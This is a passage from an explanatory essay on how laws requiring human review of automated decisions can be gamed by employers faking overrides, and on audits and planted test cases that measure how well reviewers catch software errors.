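An employer could exploit any law that treats overrides as evidence of independent review by telling its managers to reject a few highly rated candidates each month and keep a record of it. This would hurt those candidates while making the employer's review look more independent.

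### Evidence that would be harder to fake

A thorough audit of a random sample shows whether overrides help. Suppose an auditor investigates 400 cases and finds that the software was wrong in 20. The reviewers corrected 6 of those errors and overturned 11 correct outputs. Their 17 overrides would look like evidence of independent review in court, but they raised the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 25.

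The audit contains only 20 errors, a small sample for judging how well reviewers catch them. An agency can get more by planting errors. If it puts 20 invented claims with wrong recommendations in a caseworker's queue and she approves every recommendation, the agency can be about 95 percent confident that she would catch fewer than 14 percent of similar errors. Thousands of real refusals with her signature couldn't establish that, because nobody would know how many were wrong.

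None of these laws requires reviewers to catch a set share of errors. A fixed figure would be hard to choose, because it should depend on how often the software is wrong and how much harm its errors do. But where an organisation has to prove that its review is real, as Uber had to, a court or regulator could give more weight to results like these than to a job description, which would give organisations a reason to collect them.

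Planted errors work only if someone knows the right answer, so they can't test how well a caseworker decides what counts as "a reasonable time". A court can still ask whether her written reasons deal with Nina's stay in hospital, but software may have drafted them. Colorado's ban on AI assistance makes more sense in these cases than in ones with a checkable answer, where a second tool might catch a mistake the reviewer missed.
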